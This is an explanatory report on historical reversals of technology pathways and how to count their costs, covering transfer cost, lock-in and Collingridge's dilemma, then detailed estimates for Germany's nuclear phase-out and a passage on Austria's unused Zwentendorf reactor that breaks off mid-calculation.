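# Historical reversals of technology pathways and what they cost

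## What is a technology reversal, and how should its cost be counted?

A technology reversal is a decision to stop, suspend or replace a technology, or a line of research, after people have committed money, skills or institutions to it. Governments make most of these decisions, through laws, treaties and funding rules, but voters and scientists have made some too. In one small example, the European Union began phasing out the incandescent light bulb in 2009, starting with the 100-watt bulb, and lowered the permitted wattage in steps until September 2012. *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem* (Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser, 2014) uses the bulb as a test case and describes such a decision as a "sharp reversal of direction", in which governments, firms or other groups actively give up an existing commitment.

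The word "actively" matters because many technologies, such as the typewriter, fade without anyone deciding to end them. *Killing the coal*, a study of the exit from coal power, distinguishes passive fading from deliberate phasing out, and places controls, restrictions and reductions on a scale that also includes outright bans. The vocabulary is still unsettled, as Koretsky and Stegmaier point out in *Technologies in Decline* (2023), and writers use "discontinuation", "exit" and "decline" with overlapping meanings.

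Five cases cover much of the range:

- Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors in April 2023, at the end of a phase-out that it had first written into law in 2002.
- Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf and, after a referendum in November 1978, never started it.
- Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, rich countries ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerator and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer, by 1996, and other countries did so by 2010.
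- In July 1974 American biologists called for a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and by 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had set safety rules for the work.
- From October 2014 to December 2017 the US government withheld new funding from certain gain-of-function experiments, those that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to catch.

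Reversals differ in what follows them. Germany and Austria permanently left nuclear power. The CFC treaty led to a replacement, as people kept using refrigerators but with other gases in them. A moratorium is a halt intended to be temporary, and it can end with the work simply resuming or, as with recombinant DNA, with standing rules. The gain-of-function pause is harder to classify because the government lifted it but put a new review procedure in its place.

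The word "permanent" also needs some caution. Koretsky and Stegmaier note that decline can be reversed, and give the revival of coal power as an example. Some work also continues after an exit, such as caring for nuclear waste long after the last reactor has shut. Stegmaier and colleagues observe that governing the end of a system may take longer than governing the system did.

### Transfer cost and lock-in

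Changing course usually costs more than the new course itself. Economists of flood defence call the difference a transfer cost, and their standard example is a Dutch river. A town on its bank can raise the dike or widen the riverbed. Raising the dike a little costs less at first, but people then build on the newly protected land behind it. If the river later outgrows the dike, the town must move both the dike and the houses before it can widen the bed. The full cost of that path includes building and maintaining the dike, the transfer cost of moving what stands in the way, and building and maintaining the wider riverbed.

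The transfer cost can change which option looks best. In a model loosely based on the river Waal, the low dike is the best value over 40 years, too short a period to need a switch. Over 80 years, with a fast-changing climate, the best plan is to widen the river slightly first and add the low dike later. Reversing the order gives the town the same works at a higher cost, because houses have been built in the meantime. So the transfer cost depends on the order and date of the decisions as well as on the technologies.

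Transfer cost includes only what switching early adds, not the full cost of replacement. The Maeslant storm barrier near Rotterdam cost €450 million in the 1990s, and rising seas may end its useful life about 25 years early. Dutch engineers estimate that replacing it would cost roughly €956 million, including €10 million for dismantling. Rotterdam would eventually have needed a new barrier anyway, so the early switch adds only the burden of paying for it sooner and the cost of dismantling, if that also comes sooner than planned.

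Lock-in occurs when past choices have raised a society's transfer costs so much that alternatives are expensive or hard to adopt. Hanger-Kopp, Thaler and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and operationalizing path dependency*, list the mechanisms that produce it. Large initial outlays favour whoever already has a plant running, and unit costs fall as output grows. Workers and customers learn one system, other firms design products to fit it, and people come to expect it to last. Their example is MS-DOS, the 1980s operating system, which was not the best available but had compatible software and hardware and IBM's ties to business customers. They add that absolute lock-in is rare in practice. A reversal is therefore usually possible, though slow and expensive.

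### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Switching early is hard, even if waiting makes it more expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained why in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 the car's design was easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol or city smog. By the time later generations could see the damage clearly, they had built their towns around the car.

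Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve this and proposed choosing decisions that are easy to correct. In the definition Croy quotes, a decision is correctable if people can discover an error soon and cheaply, the error does little damage, and they can put it right "quickly and at little expense". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), write that technologies that are hard to correct tend to have long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure. Using many small units with low fixed costs leaves less money stranded when a choice proves wrong, but it also means losing the savings that come with size.

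Croy objects that a developer cannot spend everything on detecting and correcting errors, and must decide how much is enough. That depends on how frequent and severe the errors will be, which Collingridge said nobody can know at the start. Collingridge's partial answer was that one can judge flexibility from the system itself. This seems right, since an engineer can tell that a large reactor takes years to build without knowing anything about its future harms. But whether the flexible design is worth its extra cost still depends on some forecast of what might go wrong, and on this point Croy's argument is stronger. Croy proposes only keeping at least some correctable options among those under development.

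The record since 1980 is also less bleak than the dilemma implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law article written during the gain-of-function pause, points out that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way. A new engine still burns fuel, and chemists know what burning fuel gives off. The article treats CFCs as one of the harder cases, because scientists identified how they harm the ozone layer only after an industry had grown up around them. With recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, experts disagreed about whether the danger was real, but control was fairly easy because public funders could attach conditions to grants and the researchers were a small community who knew one another. The dilemma therefore describes a tendency whose strength varies a good deal between cases.

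### The cost ledger

Comparing such different decisions requires the same list of entries for each. The aim is to measure the social cost, which is the total cost to everyone affected, including harm to health and climate that no buyer or seller pays for. The table lists the entries, with figures for an invented plant that cost 10 to build and has 10 years left to run. Its replacement costs 3, plus 0.5 a year more to operate, and closing the plant avoids harm worth 0.4 a year.

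| Entry | What it covers | Invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Buying or building the substitute, with any transfer cost | 3 |
| Extra running costs | What the substitute costs to run beyond the old technology | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Harm from the replacement | Illness, accidents or emissions that the substitute causes | 0 |
| Lost time and knowledge | Delayed products, experiments nobody ran, skills that lapsed | 0 |
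| Legal and administrative costs | Lawyers, inspectors, committees, paperwork | 0 |
| Less harm avoided | Damage the old technology would have done | −0.4 × 10 = −4 |
| Less spending avoided | Upgrades and repairs that nobody now has to pay for | 0 |
| Net cost | | 4 |

The switch costs 8, and the avoided harm brings the net cost down to 4. Neither figure includes the 10 spent on building the plant, which is a sunk cost, meaning money that no later decision can recover. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, tells officials to leave out sunk costs because an appraisal concerns only decisions still to come.

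A closed plant is a stranded asset, meaning it has lost its value early because the activity it served has ended. The owner has lost the plant's future service, but the ledger already counts that loss as the cost of getting the same service elsewhere. Adding the 10 would count it twice. The UK government still requires officials to consider what else they could do with things already paid for, such as selling them. If the owner of the hypothetical plant could sell its turbines for 1, the net cost would fall to 3.

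How much of the spending is sunk depends on when the decision is made. If the government had made the same choice before construction began, it would have avoided spending the 10, and the reversal would have produced a net gain of 6 instead of a net cost of 4. This difference illustrates the second half of Collingridge's dilemma.

Compensation stays out of the total for a different reason, which is that it only moves losses from one group to another. Say the plant's owner pays the 3 for the replacement, customers pay the extra 5 in their bills, and the neighbours enjoy the 4 of avoided harm. If the government then pays the owner 2 in compensation, the owner's loss falls to 1 and taxpayers lose 2, while nothing changes for customers or neighbours. The total cost is still 4. The UK government calls such a payment an economic transfer, a cost to the payer and an equal benefit to the recipient,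 and requires officials to show separately who ends up better or worse off. Who gains and who loses matters a great deal in politics, and people can easily mistake a large compensation bill for the cost of the reversal itself. The time lawyers spend arguing over compensation is a real cost and should be counted. Taxes raised to pay compensation can also distort the economy, though British appraisals normally ignore this because ministers set overall budgets beforehand.

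Real estimates are more complicated than the example. Most analysts discount, giving later costs and benefits less weight. The British rate is 3.5 per cent a year for the first 30 years, so £1,000 five years from now counts as £842 today. The rate for effects on life and health is 1.5 per cent. The choice of rate matters most when the costs fall early and the benefits arrive decades later. British appraisals also normally count only effects on UK residents, which would miss most of the benefit of protecting the ozone layer. Some costs have no market price, including the time and knowledge lost when research is halted, which may be the largest cost of a halt.

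### Why every figure depends on a counterfactual

Each entry in the ledger is the difference between what happened after the reversal and what would have happened without it. Analysts have to estimate the latter, called the counterfactual, because they can only observe what did happen.

Official guidance routinely calls for a forecast of what would happen without the intervention. In the United States, Circular A-4 sets out how federal agencies should weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), at George Washington University, compared the 2003 circular with a proposed revision and found that both encourage agencies to forecast the world without the rule. The White House budget office later adopted a revised version, then withdrew it in February 2025 and went back to the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025).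 The UK government uses the phrase "business as usual" and warns that it does not mean doing nothing, because people and firms would have gone on adapting anyway. It also warns that exaggerating the costs and risks of business as usual makes intervention look too attractive, and that understating them has the opposite effect.

Small changes in what we assume would have happened without the reversal can change its net cost a lot. If the example plant would have done harm worth 0.8 a year instead of 0.4, the avoided harm comes to 8 and the net cost falls from 4 to zero. If instead the plant was old and would have closed after five years anyway, its owner would have bought the replacement regardless, so the 3 spent on it no longer counts, ignoring the fact that equipment bought earlier also wears out earlier. Five years of extra running costs come to 2.5 and five years of avoided harm come to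 2, so the net cost is 0.5.

Both kinds of assumption are open to dispute in the real cases. For a power station, analysts can at least argue from the plant's age, its output and the price of electricity. They have much less evidence for a halted experiment, because they would need to know what it would have found, how soon another laboratory would have found the same thing, and whether there would have been an accident.

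## What did Germany's nuclear phase-out cost?

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that Germany's decision to close its reactors early cost the country between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in the 2010s. Most of that sum is the value the paper places on deaths from air pollution, because coal-fired power stations replaced much of the closed reactors' electricity. The government also agreed to pay the reactors' owners a total of €2.43 billion in compensation.

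### From the exit agreement to the last reactor

Germany opened its first nuclear power stations in the 1960s and its last reactor in 1989. By 2010 nuclear power supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity. Opponents protested at planned sites in the 1970s, and in 1986 fallout from the Chernobyl accident reached much of the country. In 1998 the Social Democrats and the Greens formed a government that banned new reactors and negotiated a phase-out with the power companies. The two sides reached agreement in 2000, and parliament wrote it into law in 2002.

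Each reactor received a quota for the electricity it could still generate, which put the last closure at around 2022. Only two of the oldest reactors had shut by 2010 (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026, *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*). The report was written for the campaign group WePlanet and the Anthropocene Institute, which both favour nuclear power.

In late 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives, which moved the last closure into the 2030s, and taxed nuclear fuel in return. The Fukushima accident in Japan began on 11 March 2011. About 250,000 people demonstrated across Germany in the following weeks. The government quickly suspended the extension and took eight older reactors offline, although two of them, Brunsbüttel and Krümmel, had been idle since 2007 and 2009.

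By May 2011 ministers had decided to close those eight for good and the other nine by the end of 2022. One reactor closed in each of 2015, 2017 and 2019, and three more at the end of 2021. The last three, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, ran past the deadline until 15 April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The 2011 decision therefore cancelled the 2010 extension but largely restored the 2002 plan. The reactors lost roughly ten years of operation compared with the extension, but much less compared with the 2002 law, and that smaller loss fell mainly on the eight that closed at once. The economists assume that the reactors would have kept running, so their estimates measure the cost against the extension. If a later government would have dropped the extension anyway, the figure should be lower.

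### How the economists estimated a Germany without the phase-out

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) describe their method in detail in the working paper that became the journal article of the same title. They needed to know how each power station would have run in the same market if the reactors had stayed on. Simply comparing the years before and after March 2011 would not have shown this, because coal also became cheaper, renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017, and companies opened and closed dozens of coal and gas plants.

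The economists trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on about 4.5 million hourly records of how much electricity each large power station generated from 2015 to 2017. The model estimates how much of each plant's capacity is in use in a given hour. Its inputs include the demand for electricity, the weather, the plant's running costs and the amount of cheaper capacity available elsewhere. The economists treated each cross-border power line as another power station, so that imports could also rise and fall. Hourly records for individual plants did not exist before 2015, so they used the trained model to estimate plant output for 2010 to 2014 from data on demand, weather and fuel prices.

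They then ran the model twice, first with actual conditions and then with the output of the reactors that closed in 2011, 2015 and 2017 added back. They assumed these reactors would have run at 80 per cent of capacity on average, and less in summer, when operators schedule maintenance. Suppose that in some hour coal plants, gas plants and imports had to supply 40 gigawatt-hours, and the closed reactors would have made 6. In the second run the other sources have to supply only 34, so the most expensive plants cut back. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the phase-out.

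The model predicted yearly output well. On data withheld from its training, it explained 93 per cent of the variation in plants' annual averages and 61 per cent of the hourly variation, compared with 63 and 37 per cent for a standard linear regression. The method gives no conventional margin of error, and these checks test only its predictions for Germany with the reactor closures, not the scenario in which the reactors stayed open.

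The 80 per cent assumption looks slightly generous. It implies that German reactors would have generated 139.4 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year, compared with the 134.7 TWh they produced in 2010. Germany as a whole generated about 590 TWh in 2017.

### What replaced the reactors between 2011 and 2017

From March 2011 to the end of 2017, the phase-out cut nuclear output by an average of 53.2 TWh a year, or 38 per cent. Hard coal supplied 28.5 TWh of the replacement, gas 8.3 TWh and lignite (a soft brown coal) 6.1 TWh. Another 10.2 TWh came from a fall in net exports, though Germany still exported more electricity than it imported throughout the period.

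Burning the extra fuel released another 36.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, raising the power stations' emissions by 13 per cent. It also caused about 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution, roughly 900 of them due to hard coal. The phase-out raised wholesale electricity prices by $1.80 per megawatt-hour, or about 4 per cent.

Jarvis and colleagues turned these effects into money, in 2017 dollars:

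| Effect of the phase-out | Cost per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Fuel, other running costs and trade | 1.6 |
| Climate damage, at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Nuclear waste and accident risk avoided | −0.2 |
| Total, before rounding | 12.2 |

These yearly costs leave out investment. The phase-out saved the reactors' owners about €8.5 billion ($10 billion) in upgrades that would have been needed to keep all 17 reactors running for longer. But one earlier study estimated that by 2030 the phase-out would require 8 gigawatts more coal or gas capacity, which would cost between $8 billion and $28 billion to build. The net effect on investment therefore ranges from a saving of $2 billion to a cost of $18 billion. Even the top of that range is only about one and a half times the annual cost.

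### How much depends on the value of a life and the pollution method

Deaths make up more than two-thirds of the total, so the result depends heavily on how the economists counted and valued them. They used a value of $7.9 million per life. Such values come from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to reduce a small risk of dying, and estimates vary widely. The OECD, a group of rich countries, puts the German value at about $3 million. Using that figure reduces the cost of the deaths from $8.7 billion to $3.3 billion a year, and the total to $6.4 billion.

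The estimated number of deaths also depends on the method. For their main estimate, the economists multiplied each plant's extra fuel use by its reported emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particles, then applied published estimates of the harm from each tonne. As a check, they looked at how pollution readings at the three monitors nearest each plant changed with its output. This gave 493 deaths a year, less than half the main estimate, at a cost of $4.3 billion in the paper's text and $4.7 billion in its results table.

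The economists prefer the higher estimate because it covers more pollutants and accounts for how pollution travels. Their reason is persuasive, since the monitor method counts only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, about 7.5 per cent of the population, and fine particles drift much further. Still, using both the monitor readings and the OECD's value of a life gives a total of about $5 billion a year.

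Jarvis and colleagues valued the waste and accident risk of nuclear power at $3 per megawatt-hour, in line with earlier studies, which makes the benefit of closing the reactors $0.2 billion a year. If the risk were valued ten times higher, the benefit would be about $2 billion. That is still less than the extra running costs and climate damage, which come to $3.4 billion without counting any deaths.

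The climate damage may be smaller than estimated, because German power stations must buy emission allowances from a limited European pool, so extra emissions in Germany may have forced some cuts elsewhere. But the phase-out breaks even only if one assumes that those cuts cancelled all the climate damage, ignores every death and accepts the tenfold value for nuclear risk. It is therefore fairly certain that the phase-out had a net cost, although the size of that cost is very uncertain.

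A government might still close reactors to rule out a catastrophe, even at a high average cost. The economists calculated how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify that cost. At $12 billion a year, the phase-out would cost about $250 billion between 2011 and 2032. The highest estimate of the Fukushima accident's cost is about $750 billion, so closing the reactors early would pay off only if keeping them open carried at least a one-in-three chance of such an accident over those 21 years.

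One study they cite puts the chance of an accident on the scale of Fukushima, anywhere in the world, at 50 per cent every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors, so even at the higher rate, its proportional share of that risk amounts to about a 1 per cent chance of such an accident over 21 years. If the phase-out cost only €3 billion a year, the break-even chance would fall to roughly 10 per cent, still far above 1 per cent. An accident in a densely populated part of Germany could cost more than Fukushima did, but it would have to cost about ten times as much for the phase-out to break even at €3 billion a year.

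### Why the published estimate is lower

The working paper's $12.2 billion was worth roughly €11 billion at 2017 exchange rates, well above the €3 billion to €8 billion in the journal version. Deschenes (2022) writes in *Out of phase*, a short article about the published study, that the journal version differed by using data up to 2019 and allowing for the possibility that the phase-out had sped up investment in renewables.

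The second difference concerns the most disputable assumption in the working paper's main estimate, that Germany would have generated just as much wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. After Fukushima, the government raised its 2020 target for renewables from 30 to 35 per cent of electricity. If the phase-out led to that increase, some of the clean electricity generated in the 2010s should be counted as a benefit of the phase-out. The working paper tested this by assuming that a Germany that kept its reactors would have had 30 TWh less renewable electricity by 2017, which reduced the estimated annual cost to $10.4 billion.

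That is a reduction of only $1.8 billion, so faster renewables probably explain just part of the drop in the published figure. Choices about pollution and the value of a life can easily change the total by more than that. After the revision, coal and imports still provided most of the replacement power, and deaths still made up most of the cost. Jarvis and colleagues still concluded that the benefits would exceed the costs only if policymakers considerably overestimated the risk or cost of an accident.

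### Did renewables replace the last reactors?

The last three reactors generated 29.5 TWh in their final year, 6.3 per cent of the public electricity supply. Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, compared that year with the next in *Status Quo* (2024). Renewable output rose by 33 TWh, to about 270 TWh, which more than covered the loss. Generation from coal, gas, oil and waste fell by 26 per cent, to 154.4 TWh. Bruno Burger, who runs the institute's energy data service, concluded that renewables had replaced nuclear power and rejected the claim that coal had.

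This is compatible with the economists' findings, because Fraunhofer ISE measured how the electricity supply changed from one year to the next, while Jarvis and colleagues estimated how it differed from what it would have been if the reactors had stayed open.

Fossil generation fell, but it could have fallen further if the last three reactors had stayed open. The wind and solar farms built by 2023 would still have produced nearly all of their 270 TWh, and the reactors would have added 29.5 TWh, so Germany could have burned less coal and gas or imported less electricity.

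Germany's hard coal generation fell from 93.9 TWh in 2010 to 83.5 TWh in 2017, but the phase-out kept it 28.5 TWh a year higher over that period than it would otherwise have been. The average wholesale electricity price also fell, from about $71 to $42 per megawatt-hour, although the phase-out pushed it up slightly.

Fraunhofer ISE's data suggest that the last closures did less harm per unit of electricity than the first. Germany had net exports of 21.3 TWh in the last three reactors' final year and net imports of 23 TWh in the next. In summer 2023, cheap renewable electricity from the Alps and Scandinavia undercut German coal, and French reactors were back in service after long outages. Some of the electricity that the three reactors would have displaced was therefore already low in carbon.

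At the emission rate in the WePlanet report, keeping the reactors would have avoided about 27 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if all 29.5 TWh had instead displaced coal. The true saving would probably have been well below that, but above zero, because Germany's neighbours could have exported less electricity to Germany and burned less fossil fuel.

### Estimates for the whole phase-out

The economists' data stop in 2019, when seven reactors were still in service. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025) tried to include the later closures in a preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*. They attribute 5,800 deaths, nearly 55,900 severe illnesses and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases to the phase-out. They also estimate that without it, fossil fuels would have supplied 26.6 per cent of Germany's electricity in 2023 instead of 46.9 per cent.

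The preprint's total of 5,800 deaths is oddly low. The working paper's main estimate of 1,100 deaths a year already implies more than 7,000 by the end of 2017. The preprint probably starts counting in 2015, because its European source of hourly generation data begins only then. If we count only the fall in nuclear output below its 2015 level, Germany lost about 234 TWh by the end of 2023. At 24.5 deaths per TWh of coal power, the rate two of the same authors later used, this loss gives about 5,700 deaths. The preprint's total therefore probably leaves out most of the effect of the eight reactors that closed in 2011.

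In a report for WePlanet, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues attribute more than 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the phase-out by March 2026. The earlier 2025 edition of *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* gave 19,200 deaths and 730 million tonnes for the years to 2023. The method assumes that every reactor operating in 2010 would have kept producing the same amount each year, and counts any shortfall as lost output. It also assumes that coal replaced 98 per cent of that output until 2023, with gas taking a larger share afterwards.

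The report estimates about 23 deaths per terawatt-hour of lost nuclear power, close to the working paper's figure of about 21. Its total is much larger mainly because it counts more lost electricity over more years. The two also differ on what replaced the reactors. The working paper found that coal and lignite supplied only about 65 per cent of the replacement power.

The assumption of constant output is hard to believe for the later years. For 2024 the report counts 133 TWh of lost nuclear power, nearly all of it replaced by coal and gas. That is 86 per cent of what Germany generated from coal, gas, oil and waste in the first year after the closures. With so much nuclear power still available, Germany would probably have exported more electricity, built wind and solar farms more slowly, or closed some ageing reactors. The figure of 24,000 is best read as an upper estimate from opponents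 of the policy.

### Prices after the last closures

Wholesale electricity prices fell in the year after April 2023, to about their level before the war in Ukraine, but as with coal, they might have fallen further had the reactors stayed open. Prognos, a consultancy, estimated that keeping them open would have lowered wholesale prices in 2024 by 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 1 per cent of an average household's bill, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* (2024). For all the electricity Germany uses, that would be about €1.4 billion a year. Much of this is a transfer from customers to the owners of other power stations, so adding it to the social cost would overstate the loss.

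Some experts think the effect could grow. Sebastian Bolay of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry argued that a weak economy had hidden the effect and that prices would rise once demand recovered. Veronika Grimm, an economist who advises the government, also expected the reactors to have made a significant difference but gave no figure. Agora Energiewende, a think tank, said the effect was hard to isolate because fuel prices swung widely during the energy crisis. *An empirical estimate of the electricity supply curve from market outcomes* (2025), a statistical study of the German market, found that fuel prices were the main cause of shifts in supply and concluded that a planned phase-out need not disrupt supply.

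The annual estimates by Jarvis and colleagues do not cover the energy crisis. German nuclear output fell from 65 TWh in 2021 to 33 TWh in 2022, just as Russia cut its gas deliveries to Europe. Electricity from the three reactors that closed at the end of 2021 would have been unusually valuable in 2022. An estimate based on the calmer market of the 2010s therefore probably understates the annual cost of the later closures, even if the health damage per unit of electricity had fallen.

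A counterfactual that starts earlier is even harder to estimate. Jan Emblemsvåg, a Norwegian engineer, concluded that Germany would have spent less and emitted less if it had supported nuclear power from 2002. *Critical response to the scientific article*, by Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues at Fraunhofer, disputes this. Such a comparison requires two decades of assumptions about building costs, interest rates and policy, whereas the economists only had to add existing reactors back to an existing market.

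### Who received compensation, and for what

The power companies went to court soon after the 2011 decision. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government was allowed to end nuclear power but owed the companies appropriate compensation. Parliament amended the Atomic Energy Act to provide it, but in September 2020 the court found the amendment inadequate, and the government had to try again. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, was meanwhile pursuing a separate claim against Germany before an arbitration tribunal in Washington.

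The two sides settled in 2021. Vattenfall was to receive €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's nuclear subsidiary €42.5 million, as reported in Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*. Vattenfall's and RWE's shares made up 95 per cent of the total. In return, all four companies agreed to drop their cases and bring no new ones, according to the German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*.

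Most of the dispute concerned electricity that the companies had been entitled to generate and now could not. The settlement also covered money they had invested in their plants before the 2011 decision. The 2010 extension increased this amount because companies that expected to run their reactors into the 2030s had good reason to invest in them. When the government withdrew the extension within months, the companies could claim compensation for spending they might never have undertaken under the 2002 law.

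Jochen Flasbarth, a senior official in the environment ministry, said the price was well below both what the companies had expected and the sum at stake in Washington. He spoke for the side that had to pay, so he had good reason to present the deal favorably. Friends of the Earth Germany thought the deal was much too generous. We can't infer what the reactors were worth from either view, because a settlement also reflects each side's chances in court and its wish to end a ten-year dispute.

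The €2.43 billion settlement was a transfer from taxpayers to shareholders, so it does not add to the total cost of the phase-out. The four companies also recovered part of their losses in the market, because they owned many fossil-fuelled plants as well as the reactors. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that the phase-out reduced the operating profits of nuclear plants by $1.6 billion a year and raised those of lignite and hard coal plants by about $0.7 billion. People who breathed the extra pollution bore the largest share of the cost but received nothing from the settlement.

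## What did Austria lose by never starting Zwentendorf?

Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube north-west of Vienna, and then voted not to switch it on. As a result, it lost the electricity the reactor would have made, about 4.85 TWh a year, and paid for several years of upkeep, but saved money on fuel, waste and dismantling. The net loss depends mostly on how long the reactor would have run. A common figure for the loss is a billion euros, roughly what the owners spent on the plant in total, but they had spent much of that before the vote.

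### How a finished reactor came to a vote

Austria's conservative People's Party chose nuclear power while in government in the late 1960s, with the backing of the other main parties, the unions and the employers. The electricity companies were less keen because they could still build cheap hydropower, as the historian Bayer points out in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*. They nevertheless set up a joint company, and construction began in April 1972. The reactor had a net capacity of 692 megawatts, according to *Zwentendorf NPP*, a page by the anti-nuclear network Nuclear Heritage. Builders finished the main work in 1976 and testing began. The government's energy plan that year called for several reactors totalling 3,300 megawatts.

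Opposition spread just as the plant neared completion. In 1976 and 1977 the government held public meetings to calm people's fears, but opponents filled the halls and challenged the experts in front of reporters. In January 1978 protests forced the operators to fly the fuel in by helicopter.

Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Socialists had a majority in parliament and could have approved the start-up alone. Kreisky did not want sole responsibility for a project that both big parties had supported, so he made the People's Party's consent a condition. In the summer of 1978 its leader, Josef Taus, broke off talks. The party still favoured nuclear power in principle, but now considered the safety questions unresolved. Kreisky, who had previously rejected a referendum, then agreed to one. The constitution allowed referendums only on laws, so parliament passed an act permitting Zwentendorf to start and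 put that act to the voters (Kubalek 2010, *Das sicherste Kernkraftwerk der Welt*).

Polls had pointed to a clear yes. Shortly before the vote, Kreisky hinted at resigning if the answer was no. On 5 November 1978, 50.47 per cent voted against starting the plant, with 1,606,308 votes against and 1,576,839 in favour. Turnout was 64.1 per cent.

Bayer thinks the People's Party probably decided the result. The party told its supporters to follow their consciences, and many people in its strongholds stayed at home. Most of its supporters who favoured nuclear power might have voted yes if the party had asked them to. The American environmental scientist Meadows (1987) reported that Austrians still disagreed about whether Kreisky's involvement had gained or lost votes. The yes side would have won if 15,000 people had switched their votes, so any one of several influences could have been decisive.

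### From a narrow vote to a constitutional ban

Kreisky stayed on, and in 1979 won his party's best result since the war. On 15 December 1978 parliament had unanimously banned building nuclear power stations and starting up any that already existed. This went further than the referendum, which concerned only Zwentendorf. The ban, which was two short clauses long, could be repealed without another referendum. But the Constitutional Court noted in VfGH (1983) that the parliamentary committee that drafted the ban thought one should be held first. Both big parties agreed with the committee.

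The argument therefore continued for more than seven years. In 1980 the unions led a fairly successful petition for nuclear power, while a petition against it, started by the People's Party, fell short of expectations. Bayer writes that public opinion moved clearly towards opening the plant, whereas Meadows describes polls as evenly split. In March 1985 the Socialists, now led by Chancellor Fred Sinowatz, proposed a second referendum, but the attempt failed. They had earlier said that a second referendum would need more than a simple majority in parliament, so they depended on the People's Party. Members requested a roll-call vote on the matter on 21 March (Austrian Parliament, 1985).

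The Chernobyl accident on 26 April 1986 ended the dispute. Austrians had to throw away the first lettuce and strawberries of the spring, and Meadows reports that support for opening Zwentendorf fell to 10 per cent. According to Müller in *Austria*, the parties then began to compete over who could best fight nuclear power abroad, especially reactors near the border. In 1999 parliament unanimously wrote the ban into the constitution. The national consensus that Austrians now associate with the 1978 vote thus formed mostly after 1986.

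### What the cost figures include

Sources cite four figures for Zwentendorf. The euro amounts below are simply the schilling amounts divided by 13.76, the fixed rate at which Austria adopted the euro.

| Schillings | Euros | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 billion | 378 million | Building the plant |
| 7.2 billion | 524 million | The owner's compensation claim, before demolition costs and interest |
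| 8 billion | 581 million | The cost by completion in 1978 |
| 14 billion | 1.02 billion | All spending up to the liquidation in 1985, including upkeep |

*Atomstrom ohne AKW* (Hausensteiner, 2011) gives both the lowest and highest figures, which are compatible because they cover different periods. Meadows gives 8 billion without explaining why it exceeds 5.2 billion. The 8 billion may include interest during construction, fuel and the cost of preparing to operate, which a building price alone would leave out. The plant's owner thought the state owed it 7.2 billion, so that figure is not an independent estimate of the cost.

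None of the schilling figures is adjusted for inflation. Each is a sum of money spent in different years, and converting it to euros does not correct for that, so a billion euros understates the spending at today's prices. Meadows gives the 8 billion schillings as about a billion dollars at "present value". At 1978 exchange rates they were worth only about $550 million, so she had probably adjusted the figure to 1987 prices. The similarity between her billion dollars and the billion euros in later accounts is a coincidence.

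If the plant had cost 8 billion schillings by 1978, the owners spent another 6 billion over the next seven years. Wages can explain only a small part of this. Employing 200 people at 500,000 schillings a year each, a generous assumption for the time, would have cost 0.7 billion. Interest on the construction debt could explain much more, since a loan of 8 billion at 8 per cent would have cost about 4.5 billion over the same period. This breakdown is a guess, but it matters because the owners would have owed interest on the money already borrowed even if the reactor had started.

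### Did the vote cost the price of the plant?

The construction money was a sunk cost by November 1978, but voters could still decide whether Austria would get any electricity for it.

The price of the plant, 5.2 billion schillings, is a weak basis for even a rough estimate of what the lost electricity was worth. The estimate assumes that a sensible company would not pay more for a plant than it was worth, but the electricity companies had doubted from the start that they needed nuclear power, and Austria had no settled plan for the waste. Even if the estimate were right, the price would be counted in place of the value of the lost electricity, not added to it.

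The loss can be estimated more directly. A 692-megawatt reactor running at 80 per cent of capacity would have produced:

692 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 = 4.85 million megawatt-hours, or 4.85 TWh a year.

The 80 per cent capacity factor assumed here is the one Jarvis and colleagues used for Germany. It may be too high for Zwentendorf, because Brunsbüttel and Krümmel, two German reactors of the same type, had long outages. At 50 per cent, Zwentendorf would have generated only about 3 TWh a year. It would also have needed an operating licence and a trial run before reaching full power.

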